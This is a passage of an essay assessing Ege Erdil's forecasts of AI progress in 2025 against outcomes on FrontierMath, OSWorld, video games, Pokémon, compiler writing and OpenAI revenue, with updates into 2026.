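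AtCoder did invite such people, and Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won the ten-hour contest ahead of the company's system. Competitors spent the day improving their solutions to a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. Erdil's word "pure" arguably excludes this format. By September his forecast was right for short algorithmic contests, but AI had not shown the significant margin he thought possible and was not yet ahead in every kind of contest.

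### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems to take a specialist several hours, or several days for the hardest ones. Models may run Python code to find the answers, which are often whole numbers. The base set, Tiers 1 to 3, ranges from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, added later, contains research-level problems. Scores on the base set are the best comparison for Erdil's forecast.

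Erdil expected the best score to triple in ten months from the score of about 24% that OpenAI had announced for o3. The best score had risen to 40.7% by the end of 2025. That increase of about 17 points was a third of what he forecast. OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.2 gave 40.3%.

In October 2025, Erdil's figure seemed out of reach for existing models, even with unlimited attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), one run of GPT-5 solved 29% of the same problems, and 32 runs together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less, from 5.4 percentage points at the start to 1.5 at the end, so Epoch expected the total to level off below 50%. Epoch also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

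Adding every other run Epoch had on record brought the total to 57%, or 165 of 290 problems. Epoch estimated that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent could add about seven points, assumed another six for all other models, and arrived at a cap of roughly 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10% to be safe. That left about 20% of the benchmark apparently too hard for any existing model.

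Much of that apparent difficulty came from errors in the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set.

Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, leaving 57% unchanged. If correct answers to the faulty problems were always marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the original version. Some of the errors may not have had that effect, but it is doubtful that any model, however good, could have reached 75% in 2025.

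Epoch has since rescored the late-2025 models on the corrected problems. The figures below come from its page on GPT-5.2 and from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*.

| Model | Release | Tiers 1–3, version 2 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 67% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 51% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 34% | 5% |

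GPT-5.2 offers the fairest comparison between the two versions of the benchmark. It scores about 40% on the original and 67% on the corrected version, which closes more than three-quarters of the 34-point gap between Erdil's forecast and the published result. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive model that spends longer on each answer, comes within one point of his figure. Erdil's prediction was still wrong, because he forecast a score on the original benchmark, but it was a very good estimate of how much mathematics the best models would be able to do. Only OpenAI's models scored this high. Opus 4.5 solved only a third of the corrected problems.

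OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but the available evidence suggests that this has not given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems in the original Tier 4 that OpenAI had never seen, but only 5 of the 28 to which OpenAI had access.

The first corrected scores above 75% date from the release of version 2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 12 June reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro was only one point short of 75% in December, so another model may have been able to pass that mark earlier in 2026. The best score on Tier 4 is now 100%.

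### Mathematical research

Erdil thought that by the end of 2025 models would give mathematicians meaningful help without doing original research. Erdil expected them to struggle with work that requires deep familiarity with a narrow literature, as much of advanced mathematics does. Epoch's October results give this view some support. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved, and it was the only one that could search the web. Epoch thought web search was the likely reason, because some of the problems call for adapting obscure published results.

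He was right that models would be useful. In November 2025 OpenAI published a collection of case studies in which GPT-5 had helped researchers in mathematics, physics and other sciences. OpenAI chose these examples of its own model's work, so they show that useful help was possible but not how often mathematicians got it.

The other half of the prediction is harder to judge, because some results from 2025 went beyond assistance. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for that case. People chose the problem and supplied an automatic way to score each attempt. In December, OpenAI described how GPT-5.2 Pro helped resolve an open problem in statistical learning theory. The researchers asked the model directly for a proof,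 then checked what it produced.

Both results were new mathematics, so Erdil was wrong if "not to do original math research" is read strictly. But they were isolated successes on well-defined problems that people had selected. Models were not choosing questions and pursuing them over long periods, which fits his view that long contexts and agency were the obstacles. His forecast holds up as a description of what a mathematician could normally expect from AI in December 2025.

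It did not hold for long. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI systems have resolved several open problems. In their own test, GPT-6 Astra settled two of 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom had selected for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

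### Other forecasters

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most worked or studied in AI, usually with no more than five years' experience. Half expected machines to be able to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most answered before Erdil published his essay. Some based their SWE-bench forecasts on a best score of 55%, because AI Digest did not add o3's results until several weeks after the survey opened.

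| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts, including o3 | Survey median | Erdil | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 75% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | – | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |

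Erdil's overestimate on SWE-bench Verified was common. The survey's median was two points lower than his forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast 85% by the middle of the year. In August the best score was about ten points below that, and models did not reach 85% until 2026. Some of the survey's forecasters argued that companies were working hard to improve this score, and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once models get about halfway. Epoch thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that they had misled people. General overoptimism does not explain the error, since the survey's forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 points and on OSWorld by almost 13.

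On FrontierMath, the survey's median forecast of 40% matched the published score almost exactly, while Erdil's 75% was far too high. But the published score partly reflected mistakes in the answer key. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.2 scored 67% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%. Erdil's forecast was closer to these scores, at one to eight points too high, while the survey's median was 27 to 34 points too low.

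Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Erdil was publicly arguing that human-level AI was decades away, yet his FrontierMath forecast was almost twice the median of a group that mostly expected human-level AI much sooner. Epoch points out that a person can hold both views if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in ordinary work.

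## Did the tasks he thought too hard stay out of reach, and where did the revenue come from?

AI agents still could not play most new video games in December 2025, as Erdil predicted, and his revenue forecast for OpenAI was close. He was too pessimistic about Pokémon, because models from Google and OpenAI had finished several of the games by then, although with a lot of help from the software around them. Most of the other tasks he thought too hard are harder to judge, because benchmarks test similar abilities but not the tasks themselves.

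### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought this was because people's abilities to see and walk had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which made them feel easy, while abstract thought is recent.

Erdil (2024) gave a more detailed version of this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, two months before his forecast. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, but the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome cannot specify each connection's strength, only the brain's general structure and the way it learns. Erdil estimated that a person's brain uses the equivalent of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Leading AI models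 use at least as much computation and far more data. He reasoned that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms, and that evolution would have improved those most for abilities that are both ancient and important for survival.

He therefore expected AI to take over abstract research, software engineering and novel-writing relatively early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons later. In February 2025 he added agency and coherence over long contexts to the abilities he considered hard for AI, because animals had needed them long before people could reason abstractly. This argument is less convincing than the one about sight and movement. An animal searching for food pursues a goal, but managing a software project for a month may require quite different skills, most of them recent.

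In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks they discuss seem to show that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan suggests that progress may depend more on feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves worked, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way.

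Long programming tasks help distinguish the two explanations. They require persistence, so they should be hard for AI if Erdil is right. But a computer can often check the result, which should make them easier if Narayanan is right. METR's time horizon for software tasks grew sevenfold in the year to November 2025, which fits Narayanan's explanation better.

### The six agent tasks

Erdil named three tasks he expected agents to complete reliably on their own by the end of 2025, and three he expected them to still fail. One weakness he had in mind was processing complex images quickly, so it matters whether an agent can type commands or write a script instead of working from the screen. In the table, "undecided" means the evidence from general benchmarks is too indirect to settle the forecast.

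| Task | Forecast | State at the end of 2025 | Can an agent avoid the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a restaurant online | Success | Undecided | Rarely, because booking sites expect a person with a browser |
| Graph chess-engine ratings since 2015 | Success | Undecided, but probably right | Yes; a script can download archived pages, extract the ratings and draw the graph |
| List small companies with plenty of cash | Success | Undecided | Mostly; the US securities regulator publishes company accounts as structured data, but the agent must find share prices elsewhere |
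| Finish over 80% of new Steam games | Failure | Right | Only if a program can read the game's internal state |
| Repair a virtual machine's internet connection | Failure | Undecided, but probably too pessimistic | Yes, if the agent can run commands on the host computer |
| Replace a video's background music | Failure | Undecided | Yes, if the music has its own audio track, but Erdil specified standard editing software |

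The best general evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. The top score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the survey period. Simular (2025) announced the higher score, achieved by its Agent S, on 16 December and noted that it slightly exceeded the human baseline of 72.36%. That baseline comes from college students, some of whom had probably never used the software.

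This supports Erdil's prediction of enormous progress, but not the claim that agents would be reliable. According to Epoch AI, a typical OSWorld task takes about six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and most would take a person only a few minutes. One example is duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. An agent that fails more than a quarter of such tasks is not reliable, even allowing for the 10% or so that have serious errors. The rise in the score is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

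Agents can also do some of the work in OSWorld without using the screen as a person would. About 15% of its tasks require only a command line, and in another 30% agents can do much of the work with scripts. Agents that could run code scored considerably higher than those limited to the mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded a Python package for editing spreadsheets, even when its scaffold did not include a tool for running code.

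The same approach could work for the broken virtual machine. Erdil imagined an agent operating the host computer through a remote desktop, but network settings are text, so an agent on the host can inspect and change them with commands. That would avoid the visual difficulty without solving it, but it would still count against his broader claim that agents could not solve nontrivial problems on a user's computer.

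An agent has fewer shortcuts when booking a restaurant. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 87% of tasks on WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, but only 58.1% on the harder WebArena. Operator was therefore better at simple web tasks than Erdil's description of it suggested. Neither score measures how often an agent would book the right table without supervision.

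Scores kept rising in 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a top score of 90.2% in August. Longer tasks were still difficult. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor benchmark with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the top model, Claude Opus 5, completes 44% of the tasks in full and scores 78% with partial credit.

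### Playing video games

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could finish ten video games, including *Doom II* and *Civilization*. The models saw only the screen and a description of the goals and controls. In May 2025 the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark on average, and each reached the first checkpoint in only one game. Slow responses were part of the problem, but the best score was only 1.6% in an easier version that paused the game while waiting for the model's response.

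In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) later tested models from the end of the year on simplified versions of 100 popular games from Steam and Apple's App Store. They gave 106 people two minutes to play each of ten games, and gave seven models the same amount of game time, pausing the game every second so the model could choose its next actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. On 30% to 40% of the games, models made almost no progress. These were short episodes of simple games, so it is very unlikely that the same models could have finished 80% of the new releases on Steam.

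Erdil's explanation fits games better than it fit programming. Games keep score automatically, so a lack of feedback doesn't obviously explain the poor results, although developers may have done little training on games. Ying and colleagues found that models struggled most with games that demand memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar world works. Erdil had named similar weaknesses in staying coherent over long contexts and maintaining a detailed internal model of a situation.

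By November 2026 the gap had narrowed, at least in short tasks. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 287 tasks from 50 web games. The best commercial models averaged about 60% progress, compared with 69.4% for first-time players. The games paused while a model chose its action, and the tasks covered only parts of games, so these results do not show that models can finish most games on Steam.

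Jiang and colleagues also had a coding agent write programs that play the games. The programs read information such as the positions of visible objects directly from the game and react in real time without calling a language model. In games that expose this information, an agent can avoid both slow responses and poor vision.

### Pokémon

Erdil expected agents to struggle with Pokémon "for some time to come", but Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* within about three months. The figures below come mainly from *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 essay, and the GPT-5 result comes from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

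| Model | Game | Result in 2025 | Reasoning steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in May | 106,505 | 813 |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished | 9,454 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Unfinished in December | 48,854 so far | Over 300 so far |

GPT-5.1 took only about three times as long as a person would, on a longer game than Red or Blue, but it had a good scaffold. The best scaffolds gave a model a map that filled in as it explored, instructions to explore everything first, and a route-finding tool. People had refined them by trial and error to make up for the models' weaknesses. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that without a refined scaffold, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble getting out of the first room.

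Claude played with much less help, and its failures were the kind Erdil had predicted. Opus 4.5 spent about four days circling a gym, looking for a way through, because it did not notice a tree it could cut down. It had no lasting memory beyond its own notes, so one false entry could hold it up for days. Later it spent weeks in an office building, ignoring the key card it needed, which was on the floor.

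Erdil was right about models that had to rely mainly on their own vision and memory, but wrong if a model with a specialised scaffold counts as an agent. He did not say how much help he would allow, but an agent normally includes its tools, so the forecast was mostly wrong.

Models needed less help in 2026. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Gemini finished a Pokémon game around March with a scaffold similar to Claude's, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May. Its predecessor had been stuck for months on a late puzzle because it could not recognise the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them. The developer had also changed Claude's scaffold, for example by allowing more button presses in one step. All these models had learned about the games from online walkthroughs, so the results are weak evidence of how they would cope with an unfamiliar game.

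### Writing a compiler and a commercial game

A compiler translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Erdil thought AI would still be unable to write one from scratch for a language about as complex as Rust. The first clear result came in February 2026, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a C compiler that 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents had written for about $20,000. The compiler was around 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, but it relied on an existing compiler for one step and produced slow code.

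Carlini also reported that Opus 4.5, the model available in December 2025, could write a C compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real projects. C is simpler to compile than Rust, which checks much more about how a program uses memory. Erdil's forecast was therefore probably right at the end of 2025, but agents were already closer to succeeding than he had expected.

The evidence favours Erdil on whether AI could have developed an original game with more than $100,000 in sales, but it doesn't settle the question. Ying and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the 100 games in their test, which took about 30 minutes each. The model adapted successful games, and people played each version and told it what to fix, over an average of 4.7 rounds. Players rated the results 52 out of 100 for fun. AI could produce small, working games in 2025, but designing an original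 one that thousands of people would buy is much harder.

### Revenue

Erdil forecast that OpenAI would earn around $12 billion in 2025, and press reports in February 2026 put the actual figure at about $13 billion. His forecast of $4.5 billion for the last quarter also looks accurate, although this is inferred from run rates. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives OpenAI's run rate as $13 billion in August 2025. For the end of the year, it gives a combined run rate of about $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, of which $9 billion was Anthropic's, leaving about $21 billion for OpenAI. If revenue grew steadily between those dates, OpenAI earned about $4.5 billion in the final quarter.

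The AI Digest survey's respondents did much worse. Their median forecast for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Erdil, who could draw on OpenAI's own projection, had expected that company alone to exceed $16 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, and Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

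Erdil's view that agency and long-context work would drive the growth is harder to test. Coding agents need those abilities as well as programming skill, so it's impossible to tell from their sales which mattered more. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which may explain why revenue grew even faster in 2026. Models could already solve many small programming problems in early 2025, and the main change was that they could work on larger ones for longer. That supports Erdil's emphasis on agency, but the breakthrough product was for programmers, and he had expected most of the value to come from more mundane work.

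Opus 4.5 also came out too late to explain most of the revenue in 2025. Some of that year's growth came from more people using existing products, and You and Bye do not separate this from the effect of better models. Erdil's claim is therefore plausible for 2026 but unproven for 2025, the year he was forecasting.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached about $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic reportedly accounted for $65 billion and OpenAI for just over $40 billion, but accounting differences raise Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

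### Erdil's later views

During 2025 Erdil left Epoch and co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. He continued to argue that human-level AI was probably decades away, but he did not rule out a much earlier date. In Erdil's essay of March 2025, he estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumed that the required total was equally likely to fall within any tenfold range between what the field had already used, at most 1e30 FLOP, and 1e45 FLOP, an upper limit based on evolution. If the field's cumulative computation grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover three of those 15 ranges:

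log₁₀(1,000) ÷ (45 − 30) = 3 ÷ 15 = 20%

He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong. He then argued that the true probability should be significantly higher, since developers could make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That was 14 years away, sooner than the several decades he had defended in 2025, though the two forecasts may not have been for exactly the same milestone.
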